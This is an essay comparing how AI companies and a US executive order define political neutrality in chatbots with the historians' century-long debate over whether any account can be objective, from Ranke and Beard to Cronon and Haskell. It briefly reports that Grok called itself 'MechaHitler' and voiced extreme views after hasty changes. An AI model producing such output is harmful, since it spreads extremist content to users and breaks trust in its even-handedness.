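# Political neutrality in language models and the historians' debate over objectivity

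## What AI companies and governments mean by a neutral assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions and carry out written requests. Each runs on a large language model, a computer system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. *AI's Political Architecture*, a late-2025 essay on how Americans perceive slant in AI, gives a survey estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. The companies that make these assistants promise, in differing words, that the answers will not favour a political side. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only models that meet a similar standard. Historians have argued for more than a century over whether any account can be neutral when its author must choose what to include and how to tell it, and the same question applies to a chatbot's reply.

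The research behind that essay included the question "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" A reply could include prisoners whom courts cleared after a death sentence, the evidence on deterrence, the wishes of victims' families, the cost of appeals, racial disparities in sentencing, or the practice of other democracies, but four or five paragraphs have room for only a few of the relevant points. Choosing among them is selection, the choice of which facts, arguments and sources to include in an account.

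A reply also frames the facts it selects through wording, order, emphasis and storyline, which give those facts their meaning. "Capital punishment" and "state killing" refer to the same act. A reply that opens with a murdered child reads differently from one that opens with an innocent man on death row, even if the rest is identical. The United States looks like an outlier for keeping the death penalty when compared with Western Europe, but not when compared with Japan and India, which keep it too. The reply must also either reach a verdict or withhold one, and "it depends on your values" is itself a position, since many people on both sides think the evidence or the moral argument settles the matter.

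Readers notice these choices. Americans who read several models' replies to the question judged that one from Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a marked left slant, one from Amazon's Nova leaned fairly far right, and one from Google's Gemini was neutral.

### How a model comes to answer as it does

Nobody writes a model's political replies in advance. They come out of several stages of work, and slant can enter at each.

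Engineers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model picks up facts, phrases and habits of argument roughly according to how often they occur there. People who publish a lot are overrepresented in the collection, and the engineers' decisions about what to filter out also affect which opinions are common in it.

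A model fresh from this stage continues text but makes a poor assistant, so AI companies train it further. People or other models rate its answers, and a procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make the higher-rated kinds of answers more likely. Companies can also use written principles instead of case-by-case ratings. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, writes down a set of traits and rewards the model for responses that come closer to them, a process it calls character training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a long rulebook called the Model Spec. Its "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users.

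After training a model, a company can still steer it through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins and that the company can rewrite without retraining. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic puts its political guidelines into the system prompt of its own chat service, and that this makes a substantial difference, though it is "not a foolproof method". Customers who build their own products on Claude do not have to follow those guidelines and may configure the model to reflect their own perspectives, so a model that is balanced in one product can be openly partisan in another.

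Many assistants also search the web. A search system then picks a handful of pages before the model writes its answer, and for a question about current crime figures, that choice may matter most. OpenAI excluded web search from its own study of political bias because search "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it means the results don't cover the part of the product where selection is easiest to see.

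### What the companies promise

"ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." So begins OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), in which the company commits itself to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". OpenAI then divides bias into five kinds, which it uses a second model to score. A reply is biased if it

- dismisses the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts;
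- picks up the user's charged language and amplifies it;
- presents political opinions as the model's own;
- emphasises one perspective, or omits others, where several deserve a hearing;
- declines a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's definition of bias covers selection and framing as well as stated opinion. OpenAI says a reply may be biased "even when individual facts are correct", but it counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for a single side. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate on each topic, and a partisan whose view is ruled out will not regard the result as neutral.

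OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, several times. The first version, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours. By February 2025 the company had put such rules under the heading "Seek the truth together", and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the aim as helping users make their own best decisions while "avoiding steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through that version rule by rule. Its list pairs the objective point of view with a rule on presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and includes a ban on helping anyone with the targeted manipulation of political views. In an early complaint, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated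 its 187-page rulebook* called it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that the choice of important context can be separated from controversy.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company organises its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neutrality is not one of the five, but objectivity remains a strong default one level below them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what they seem to want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots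 that flatter their users. The new layout probably matters less than it appears to, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the text is evidence of what the company wants but only indirect evidence of what users will get.

OpenAI has never promised neutrality between all positions either. Under the October 2025 version of its rules (OpenAI, 2025), the model must not praise or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, and the approved reply to a plain question about the Islamic State is labelled "factual and discouraging". Another approved reply argues, at the user's request, that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is outdated and harmful, and cites the findings of major medical bodies. Some readers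 will object to this second reply, though few will object to the first. Both reflect OpenAI's judgment about which questions call for balance.

Anthropic prefers the word "even-handedness". It wants Claude to give opposing political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" and not to volunteer political opinions. Claude should stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic, use neutral rather than loaded terms "where possible", and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, it should also make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

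Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on traits that include some about politics, written in the first person as if Claude were speaking. In one, Claude tries to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In another, it respects traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints". In a third, it avoids taking strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree".

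The trait about being unidentifiable is odd if taken literally, because it concerns only what readers can detect. A model could satisfy it by having no lean or by hiding one well. The trait also assumes that politics runs from liberal to conservative, which fits the United States better than it fits most countries. Anthropic calls the traits experimental, says it revises them regularly, and writes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". It has also published a constitution for Claude, a general statement of the character it wants the model to have. Mowshowitz contrasts this approach with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

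The other large developers describe their aims in less detail. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has vowed to make its model Grok "politically neutral". *AI's Political Architecture* discusses that vow alongside the hasty changes Musk pushed through, after which Grok adopted the name "MechaHitler" and expressed a range of extreme views. Meta pursued neutrality on its social networks by adjusting content policies and setting up outside oversight, then cut back its fact-checking and moderation after the 2024 election. Those policies concerned Meta's platforms, not its Llama models, but they show a company's idea of neutrality changing with the political climate.

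In Google's best-known episode, Gemini gave too balanced an answer. In February 2024 a user asked it whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. The reply called both bad and left each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that particular fault.

Commercial and political pressure is behind much of this. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, reports that complaints of bias have become a serious business risk for the industry, and that David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. This pressure helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their models' political bias within five weeks of each other in autumn 2025. It is not the only reason for the companies' promises, since Anthropic began training for even-handedness more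 than a year before Trump's order.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order covers only government purchases, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace. Agency heads may buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

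The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's responses unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

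That last exception leaves room for a disclosed perspective, a standpoint that a developer states openly instead of claiming to have none. The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, to write guidance within 120 days, by 20 November 2025, and to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It is hard to tell how much room the order leaves, because its requirement of "neutral, nonpartisan tools" comes first and has no such exception. The order also bans only judgments that developers encode "intentionally", so a slant that a model absorbed from its training text, without anyone planning it, does not obviously break the ban.

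The order enforces the two principles through contracts. Once OMB issued the guidance, every new federal contract for a language model had to include them. If a vendor breached the principles and failed to fix the problem, and the agency ended the contract as a result, the vendor had to cover the cost of removing the system. Agencies were to revise existing contracts where practicable and had 90 days from the guidance to adopt their own procedures. The order also directed OMB to allow exceptions for national security systems and to avoid being too prescriptive.

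An obvious objection to the order is that it names only one side's dogmas. Its only example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it includes the suppression of facts about race or sex but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models on the day of the signing. Some of the order's complaints are fair by almost anyone's standard, such as the complaint that an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and of America's Founding Fathers. But Americans disagree about whether systemic racism helps to explain who receives a death sentence, and a model that kept the concept out of its answer would be taking a side, as would one that took the concept for granted.

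### Four promises under one name

The companies and the White House use "neutral", "objective", "unbiased" and "even-handed" interchangeably, and so mix at least four different promises.

The most modest form of neutrality is for the model to express no opinion of its own. OpenAI counts the model's personal political expression as a form of bias, and Anthropic tells Claude not to volunteer views. This is fairly easy to check, but it guarantees little, because a reply about the death penalty can avoid phrases like "I think" and still present only the case for abolition.

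Equal treatment of sides means that if one user wants an essay for abolition and another wants one for retention, both should get the same quality of help. Developers test this by sending a model matched requests from opposing sides. Two fiercely one-sided essays would pass if they were equally good, because the test compares the two replies and reveals little about either one alone.

Accuracy, which the order calls "truth-seeking", requires an answer to follow the evidence. When the evidence favours one party's claim, an accurate answer will favour it too, so accuracy is not really a form of neutrality.

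Nobody quite promises that an assistant will have no effect on its readers' politics, which would be the most demanding promise. OpenAI's 2024 rule was that the model should not *try* to change minds, and most of Anthropic's language is also about trying. Anthropic comes closest to a promise about results with a trait under which Claude avoids rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but "unduly" leaves room for a lot of influence. Neutrality can be in aim, where nobody sets out to favour a side, in content, where the text favours none, or in effect, where readers end up no closer to either side. The order's ban on intentionally encoding judgments is about aim, and OpenAI's rule on lopsided coverage is about content. A developer can keep either promise and still shift opinion across millions of conversations.

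Two of the four can conflict in an ordinary exchange. Suppose a man supports the death penalty mainly because he believes it costs less than life imprisonment, and he asks an assistant whether it does. Suppose also that every audit in his state has found that capital cases cost more. An accurate reply would remove his main reason and might well change his mind. To leave his politics alone, the assistant would have to state the finding vaguely or bury it. Anthropic's guidelines offer support for both accuracy and leaving his politics alone, since Claude should "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness" on every topic, while one of its trained traits describes its role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs".

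Most people would probably want accuracy to take priority. *AI's Political Architecture* recommends roughly that: lay out the main perspectives where values compete or the evidence is mixed, and speak plainly where the evidence is overwhelming. It calls telling these cases apart "enormously difficult". The cost of a trial is a simple case, but whether to abolish the death penalty involves cost, deterrence, error and what offenders deserve, and deciding which of these is central already shapes the answer.

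## The historians' argument that every account selects and frames

Historians made similar promises long before language models existed. In 1824 Leopold von Ranke, a German scholar who did much to base history on archives and original documents, wrote in the preface to his first book that he wanted only to show the past as it actually was ("wie es eigentlich gewesen"). The American historian Samuel Eliot Morison quotes the full sentence in *Faith of a Historian* (1951), and it is fairly modest. Ranke wrote that others had given history the job of judging the past and instructing the present, and that his book would attempt nothing so lofty. Many later historians read the phrase as a rule that the whole profession should work from the documents, keep their own politics out, and report what happened.

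In March 1898 Lord Acton, the professor of modern history at Cambridge, turned the ideal into instructions for the scholars he had recruited to write the *Cambridge Modern History*, a multi-volume work with a specialist for each chapter. They were to write as if from the middle of the Atlantic and not from Greenwich. Their account of Waterloo, the 1815 battle that ended Napoleon's rule, had to satisfy the French, English, Germans and Dutch alike. Nobody should be able to tell, without looking at the list of authors, where one contributor stopped and another began, although the contributors he named included an Anglican bishop, a Nonconformist theologian and a Benedictine monk. Anthropic trains Claude to be politically unidentifiable in much the same way.

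Acton wanted neutral content and tested for it by imagining how readers would react. A chapter might pass that test by skipping whatever its readers dispute, such as whether British or Prussian troops decided Waterloo. Similarly, the American historian Charles Beard (1935) observed in *That Noble Dream* that Ranke's history of the popes pleased both Catholics and Protestants, at least those of the upper classes. Jesuit critics objected that Ranke had avoided the main question, which was whether Christ had founded the papacy, as it claimed, or men had built it through false claims and cunning. It's hard to see how Ranke could have satisfied everyone, because a devout Catholic would consider a history wrong if it left that question open.

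Acton's plan also had a storyline. Figgis and Laurence (1906), in *Acton as a Professor*, saw in it his conception of history as "the development of civilised freedom and growth of European culture". Acton told his contributors to cover each nation according to how much it had contributed to the common fortunes of mankind. Nobody can apply that rule for selection without some view of what mankind's fortunes are. Acton's health broke down when nearly two volumes were in type. The work came out under other editors and, according to Figgis and Laurence, "expressed ideals not altogether the same".

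### Becker and Beard against the ideal

Historians already knew that they had to select facts. An essay in the American Historical Association's *The Writing of History* (1926) says that they "can not write history life-size" and must choose among thousands of facts. It still holds that a good historian could show readers the facts as if through clear, colourless glass. Carl Becker and Charles Beard each used a presidential address to the association to attack this ideal, and denied that anyone could achieve it.

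*Everyman His Own Historian* (Becker, 1931) received a standing ovation when Becker delivered it as an address in Minneapolis in December 1931, and the American Historical Association (2009) still counted it as the most quoted speech in its archive. The address begins by separating two things that people call history: the events that once happened, which nothing can change, and the series of events that people affirm and remember, which changes as their knowledge does. Nobody can check the remembered version against the events, because the events are gone and have left only traces, mostly documents.

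Becker then follows an ordinary man, Mr. Everyman, on a day when he has to pay for some coal. Everyman reads in his pocket book that he owes Smith for twenty tons. Smith looks in his own ledger and finds that he passed the order on to Brown. Brown's records agree, so Everyman pays Brown, and that evening he finds Brown's bill among his papers at home. Becker points out that Everyman has done everything a historian does. He consulted documents, found that they conflicted, compared them and settled what had happened. It never occurred to him to collect all the facts about coal, because his purpose determined which ones mattered. He was careful because he had a stake in the answer and didn't want to pay twice.

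Everyman is much less careful about matters that have no practical effect on him. He may believe all his life that Congress signed the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776, though the members signed the finished copy on 2 August. A professional historian is supposed to care about the date. But Becker argues that professionals resemble Everyman in another way, because the needs of their own time shape which events they think worth telling and what they take those events to mean.

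Becker's example is the French historian Fustel de Coulanges, who told applauding students that history was speaking through him. Fifty years later, Becker says, anyone could see that the views were Fustel's own. The students were applauding a selection of events showing that French institutions did not come from the Germans, which the French of that period badly wanted to hear. The example is a good one because Becker does not accuse Fustel of factual error or of trying to mislead. He thinks Fustel was all the more skilful because he did not realise what he was doing.

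Becker argues that historians shape a fact as soon as they put it into words. Writing history is "not comparable to dumping a barrow of bricks", because a brick keeps its shape wherever it lands, whereas the shape of a fact depends on the words and on the other facts around it. He goes too far when he adds that facts left to themselves "do not exist, not really", until somebody affirms them, since by his own distinction the events happened whatever anyone says about them. His argument doesn't need the stronger claim, and he insists in the same address that establishing the facts is "the first duty of the historian". He calls it an illusion, however, to hope that the meaning will then follow without anyone's help.

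Two years later Beard (1933), in *Written History as an Act of Faith*, gave the argument a tighter form. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The known facts about any large part of the past are far too many to tell.
2. Facts do not select or arrange themselves, so the historian has to do it.
3. To select and arrange is to judge what matters, and these judgments follow the historian's frame of reference, meaning his beliefs about what is necessary, possible and desirable.
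4. Every historian has such a frame, though it may be well informed or "a mere aggregation of confusions".
5. So every written history reflects the frame of whoever wrote it.

Beard's most famous book, on the making of the US Constitution, shows how a frame affects which evidence a historian looks for. A historian who thinks economic interests drive politics will look up what property the delegates of 1787 owned, as Beard did, while one who thinks ideas drive politics will read their speeches. Both can report their findings accurately and still give readers different accounts of how the Constitution came about.

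Beard considers whether a historian could avoid selection by choosing a topic small enough to cover completely, such as the price of cotton in Alabama between 1850 and 1860. He replies that the historian must still have had some reason to think the topic worth his labour, and is pretending that it has no connection with anything else. The example supports Beard's argument more strongly than he shows, because enslaved people picked that cotton and even a flawless table of prices would not mention them.

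Collecting every document would not give a historian a complete account either. In *That Noble Dream* Beard adds that the records cover only part of what happened, and that historians usually read only part of the records. Morison, who disliked most of Beard's conclusions, gives the example of two officers at the US Naval War College who, with part-time help from a third, spent two years writing 400 pages on the battle of Savo Island, which lasted 42 minutes on a night in August 1942. The result was still an approximation, because some of the records had sunk with the ships and nobody could recover what each of about ten thousand sailors had seen and done.

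A historian may also sincerely feel that his selection simply followed the evidence. Beard answers that historians who say this about their own books rarely grant it to anyone else's, unless the other author shares their outlook. He later gave an example in *That Noble Dream*. Ranke once told the American historian George Bancroft that Bancroft's history of the United States was the best book ever written from the democratic point of view. Bancroft was not sure this was praise, and replied that any democracy in his history came from the events themselves. Ranke himself supported the Prussian king against demands for a democratic constitution in 1848, and welcomed the German victory of 1871 as a defeat for revolution. Beard asks whether Ranke never suspected that he too might be writing from a point of view.

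This evidence concerns only two men, and a hostile witness chose it, but it bears on Acton's test of the unidentifiable author. People notice a frame most easily when they don't share it, so an author whose readers all share his frame will seem to have none.

### What Beard did not give up

Beard explicitly rejected the conclusion that history is just opinion, though many people have taken him to mean that. If every idea about history is only a product of its time, he argued, then so is that claim, and it will pass like the rest. The relativist, in Beard's phrase, "will surely be executed by his own logic". He also argued that someone who calls an account relative to its circumstances must ask what those circumstances were relative to, and so on, until he arrives at the whole of what actually happened, which isn't relative to anything.

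Neither argument fully refutes relativism. A relativist could accept that his view is a product of the 1930s and still say that it is true, but then everybody else could say the same about their own views. Explaining where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true, so the fact that Bancroft's book was a product of a democratic age doesn't by itself make any sentence in it false.

Beard also kept the scientific method, by which he meant patiently checking documents against one another. He called it the only way to get accurate knowledge of historical facts, and "the chief safeguard against the tyranny of authority, bureaucracy, and brute power". In 1935 he repeated that competent scholars can agree on many particular truths and on large bodies of fact, but they can't know the whole past as it was, free of anybody's frame. *That Noble Dream* argues that historians should keep these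 two kinds of knowledge separate, and much of the later quarrel comes from people who conflated them.

The argument that gave the 1933 address its title is its weakest. Beard claims that anyone who writes history must commit, knowingly or not, to one of three views of history as a whole: it is chaos, it moves in cycles, or it moves in some direction. Because the evidence fits none of them completely, he says, the choice is an act of faith. His own guess was that history was moving towards "a collectivist democracy". None of this follows from the argument about selection. A historian studying cotton prices needs a view about what matters in the cotton trade, but does not need one about where humanity is going.

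### Two histories of the Dust Bowl

Becker and Beard mostly discuss which facts a historian picks. In his 1992 essay *A Place for Stories*, the environmental historian William Cronon compared two books published in 1979, Paul Bonnifield's *The Dust Bowl* and Donald Worster's *Dust Bowl*. Both cover the years of drought and enormous dust storms on the southern Great Plains in the 1930s. Bonnifield and Worster had worked through many of the same documents, picked largely the same facts, and agreed on most of them.

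In Bonnifield's book the Dust Bowl is a natural disaster that people overcame. The rains failed, and families struggled to keep their farms and homes. Most were resourceful and brave, and they kept building schools, churches and businesses through the worst of it. Because they stayed, the country later ate and lived better. If the book has human villains, they are the government planners who thought they knew the land better than the farmers did.

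Worster describes the same decade as a disaster that people caused. Drought is normal on a dry plain, and grass had held the soil in place through many earlier ones. Then a farming culture bent on getting as much as possible out of the land ploughed up the grass. Worster argues that the catastrophe happened because that culture was working as it was supposed to, not because of ignorance or bad luck.

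These books differ mainly in their framing: who the main character is, whether the drought is an attacker or part of the setting, and whether the story is one of improvement or decline. Bonnifield knows that farmers had ploughed the grassland, and Worster knows that many families stayed and that the rain came back. Correcting a few errors would not make the books agree, and adding the facts one author emphasises to the other's book would not overturn either conclusion.

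Hayden White, a historian and literary theorist, had already offered a general account of this in *Metahistory* (1973). In White's scheme a historian first has a chronicle, a bare list of events in order of date. He makes a story of it by giving it a beginning, a middle and an end, so that one event becomes an opening and another an outcome. He then gives the story a plot of a kind that readers know from literature, and the kind of plot tells them what sort of thing happened. White names four:

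- romance, in which a hero triumphs over the world;
- tragedy, in which a fall reveals the limits people live under;
- comedy, in which opposed forces are at least partly reconciled;
- satire, in which people turn out to be captives of the world and the hopes of the other plots look naive.

White found all four kinds of plot among the great historians of the nineteenth century. He classed Ranke, who said he only wanted to show how it was, as a writer of comedy, because in Ranke's books the conflicts of churches and states tend to settle into a stable European order. White argues that nothing in a list of events makes it a tragedy or a comedy. The same battle may end one nation's tragedy and complete another's romance, which is why the account of Waterloo that Acton wanted would be so hard to write. In White's scheme, Bonnifield's account of the Dust Bowl is fairly close to romance and Worster's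 to tragedy.

A neutral historian might try to leave out the plot, if that is what divides the two books. Cronon tried this by writing a short history of the Plains as a bare list of events. People and animals crossed the Atlantic, and horses appeared on the Plains. Native peoples hunted bison on horseback, newcomers arrived, there was fighting, and the bison disappeared. Native peoples moved to reservations. Settlers ploughed the grass, and railways came. In the 1930s there was a bad drought with many dust storms, and then it ended. Farmers pumped water from underground, and some of them now have financial trouble.

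Cronon admitted that the result was peculiar, as if a child were trying to tell a story without knowing how. Removing the causes had also removed most of the sense. "Native peoples moved to reservations" sounds as though they chose to move. The sentence isn't neutral, because leaving out why they moved suits the people who forced them to.

Even in the list, Cronon had included only the events he thought important, and those events began to form small stories about the coming of the horse or the conquest of the Plains peoples. A pure chronicle would have to include everything, giving one farm's morning milking in 1897 the same space as the destruction of the bison. Nobody could write such a chronicle or learn anything from it.

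The experiment is useful because it separates selection from framing as far as possible. A fault of selection can be repaired by adding the missing facts, as when a history of the Plains leaves out the reservations. A fault of framing remains even when all the facts are present, because it lies in how the author has connected them. In practice, selection and framing affect each other. Cronon removed as much framing as he could, but his selection brought some of it back. An author who opens with the ploughing of the 1920s instead of the drought of the 1930s is choosing both facts and a plot.

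### Smith and Morison reply

Theodore Clarke Smith, a professor of American history at Williams College, answered the critics at the association's meeting in December 1934. He divided the profession into the scholars of the previous fifty years who had followed "the ideal of the effort for objective truth", which he called a noble dream, and writers who did not "consider it necessary to be impartial or even fair", particularly those who explained politics by economics. If the latter won, he said, the association might as well disband, because its founding assumptions would be gone. Beard took the phrase "noble dream" for the title of his 1935 reply, and Peter Novick reused it in 1988 for a history of the whole dispute. Thomas Haskell then answered Novick's book.

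Smith objected to the consequences of the argument about selection, but he did not show that any step of it was false. He argued that historians who stop believing in impartiality will stop trying for it, and their work will get worse. This worry is serious even if nobody can achieve impartiality, since Smith's formula asked only for "effort". Beard answered that the two sides shared the same aims and took the same care with documents, but differed over whether anyone could finally reach the objective truth of history. That is fair as a description of Beard, but it doesn't address what happens to less scrupulous historians when they hear that nobody can be neutral.

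Beard also poked fun at Smith's description of the adoption of the Constitution as the victory of "straight-thinking national-minded men" over narrower and more local opponents. The description is an especially clear case of framing. *That Noble Dream* notes that a historian using an economic interpretation at least does not ask who was thinking straight, and goes on to ask how some men came to be national-minded.

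Morison replied in his own presidential address in December 1950, two years after Beard's death. His reply is the better one, partly because he concedes so much. He stands by Ranke's sentence but grants that a historian's values influence how he selects and arranges facts, and that complete scientific objectivity is out of reach. He says that no historian of his generation had ever pretended otherwise, and that Ranke would have admitted it too if pressed.

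Morison disagrees about what a historian should do about it. He holds that the basic task is still to find out what happened and why. After honesty, he values balance, which he calls *mesure*. The historian of a labour union has to consider the employers, and the historian of an industry has to consider its workers. A historian should also try to understand the motives of people he dislikes, point out the mistakes of those he loves, and be at least as sceptical of his own preconceptions as of other people's books. Morison says every honest historian has at some time thrown out the frame he started with and built another to suit the facts he found. If so, Beard's "inexorably" is too strong, because evidence can change which frame a historian uses, even though he always has one.

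Morison's main example was Beard's last book, published in 1948, which argued that President Franklin Roosevelt had manoeuvred Japan into attacking Pearl Harbor. Morison says that Beard misstated few facts and reached his conclusion by "ingenious arrangement and selection", by leaving out the surrounding circumstances, and by innuendo. The example shows that Morison's "corpus of ascertained fact" is not enough to make a history good, since Beard's book was mostly made of such facts. It also shows that Beard could not defend the book by saying that everyone selects, because Morison could say what was wrong with this particular selection.

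Morison was less good at spotting his own frame. In the same address he blames historians who belittled war for leaving young Americans "spiritually unprepared" for the Second World War, and asks the profession to "deal gently with your people's traditions". A pacifist would not have found that neutral. He was candid about party politics, though. He says that around 1900 nearly every general history of the United States favoured the Federalists, the Whigs and the Republicans, and that by 1950 nearly every good one followed the line from Jefferson and Jackson to Franklin Roosevelt. He followed it himself, because his early research on the New England Federalists had persuaded him that they were stupid and narrow-minded. He still thought the result was unbalanced and unhealthy, and called for a new history from "a sanely conservative point of view".

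It is surprising that Morison, a defender of Ranke, wanted a conservative history of the country. If one honest historian could simply report what happened, the country wouldn't need a conservative version as well. Morison seems to have thought that conscientious historians could each be fair and still all lean the same way, and that the remedy was a historian who leaned differently.

### How far the argument goes

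The core of the argument holds. Smith did not refute its premises, and Morison accepted most of them. Nobody can tell everything, so every author has to choose what to include, and choosing requires some idea of what matters. Every account therefore has a standpoint, and an author who claims to have none is mistaken. Cronon's failed list illustrates this more vividly than any of the presidential addresses.

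A standpoint need not be political, however. Beard's frame of reference includes every belief that guides selection, and many of those beliefs have nothing to do with parties. When Mr. Everyman looks for his coal bill, his frame leads him to read the ledgers and ignore the rest of the coal industry. A Republican and a Democrat who owed the same money would have opened the same ledgers. Politics enters as the question moves from what someone owes to who was to blame, and it is hard to keep out of an explanation of why the Plains turned to dust. Beard's argument shows that a frame is always present, but one has to investigate a given topic to learn how much slant the frame produces.

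The argument that every account selects and frames does not imply that all accounts are equally slanted. It applies both to the 400 pages on Savo Island and to the work of the regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which Morison brings up because its writers produce a new past with every change of policy, so it can't distinguish the two. Historians routinely use other standards to do that, and Cronon gives one. A history of the Plains that told of steady progress and never mentioned the Dust Bowl would be suspect at once, even if every sentence in it were true, because it would leave out something that bears directly on its conclusion.

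The idea that all accounts are equally true is even weaker. Bonnifield and Worster disagree partly about what caused the dust, and later researchers have studied that question. Geoff Cunfer, in *On the Great Plains* (2005), compared records of ploughing and weather across the region and found that drought explained the dust better than ploughing did, which supports Bonnifield. Benjamin Cook and colleagues (2009) ran a climate model of the 1930s and found that the simulated drought was closer to the real one when they included the bare soil and dust from failed farms, which supports Worster. Neither result settles whether the farmers were heroes, but a historian who ignored both would now write a worse account.

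White long resisted this kind of conclusion. In *Metahistory* he held that the best reasons for preferring one way of writing history to another are moral or aesthetic, not that one is truer. When critics raised the Holocaust, he conceded in a 1992 essay that the facts would justify rejecting a history that told the story of the Third Reich as a comedy and presented this as a literal account. If the facts can rule out one plot, it is hard to see why they could never count against others, though usually less decisively.

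Acton's ideal survives in a more limited form. James G. Randall, another president of the association, said in 1952 that the opposite of objectivity would be one pattern of history for German readers and another for French ones. He thought historians had sometimes avoided this, as British writers had on the American Revolution. A historian who knows which parties he must be fair to can check his draft for fairness to each, so he could probably write a chapter on Waterloo that French, English, German and Dutch readers would all accept. That chapter would still treat nations and generals as most important, and the farmers whose fields the armies fought over might have wanted a different account.

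## How historians defend objectivity without neutrality

Peter Novick, a historian at the University of Chicago, drew on American historians' private letters as well as their books for his 1988 history of the dispute over objectivity. In its introduction, *Nailing jelly to the wall*, Novick calls objectivity "the rock on which the venture was constituted" and the quality historians have prized most. He describes it as "a sprawling collection of assumptions, attitudes, aspirations, and antipathies" rather than a single idea.

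The ideal of objectivity includes the beliefs that a true account matches a real past, that facts exist before anyone interprets them, that historians find patterns rather than make them, and that a historian should be a neutral judge and never an advocate. Historians can accept some of these beliefs and reject others, so two who both praise objectivity may agree on little. Novick refused to say whether he was for or against objectivity. He thought the idea was too confused to be right or wrong, and that calling a book objective conveyed nothing useful.

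Much of his evidence comes from comparing what historians professed with what they did. Around 1900, for example, white historians from the North and the South wanted an account of the Civil War era that both regions could accept. Southerners mostly conceded that secession had been wrong, and Northerners conceded that Reconstruction, the attempt after the war to remake Southern politics and give freed slaves the vote, had been a disgraceful mistake. The resulting account was roughly neutral between the two regions but badly unfair to black Americans, whom hardly anyone had consulted. Many historians nonetheless regarded it as impartial.

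### Haskell's reply

Thomas Haskell, of Rice University, admired Novick's book but rejected its conclusion in his 1990 review essay, "Objectivity Is Not Neutrality". Novick's definition of objectivity required historians to be neutral judges, so he could count it as a failure of objectivity whenever a historian took sides, but Haskell dropped that requirement.

Haskell began from the difference between scholarship and propaganda. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Reluctant Historian* quotes the central passage, in which he argues that scholarship depends on a minimum of "ascetic self-discipline". Historians have to give up wishful thinking, accept bad news, and drop appealing interpretations that fail simple tests of evidence and logic. Most important, they have to set their own perceptions aside long enough to enter sympathetically into rivals' views, including those they find repugnant.

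Haskell calls this detachment. A detached historian gets some distance from her first convictions and tries out others that do not come naturally to her, but she does not have to give up her own. If she can state the case for slavery as well as the slaveholders did, she can still condemn it, and she will know exactly what she is condemning. Detachment is also a matter of degree, so it does not require the historian to escape her standpoint completely, which Becker and Beard had argued was impossible.

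Neutrality means taking no side, and it doesn't require detachment. A writer who knows little about a quarrel can be neutral by placing himself halfway between the parties without understanding either. Haskell saw nothing to admire in such neutrality, and he thought objectivity was compatible with strong political commitment.

Noll explains in *History Wars III* that Haskell considered Novick's own research the best possible support for Haskell's defence of objectivity, and not for Novick's scepticism. Although Novick thought objectivity was an empty notion, he had read widely among people he disagreed with, reported their reasons fairly, and built a case that his opponents had to take seriously. If famous historians let their interests sway them, that is a reason to do the work better rather than give it up.

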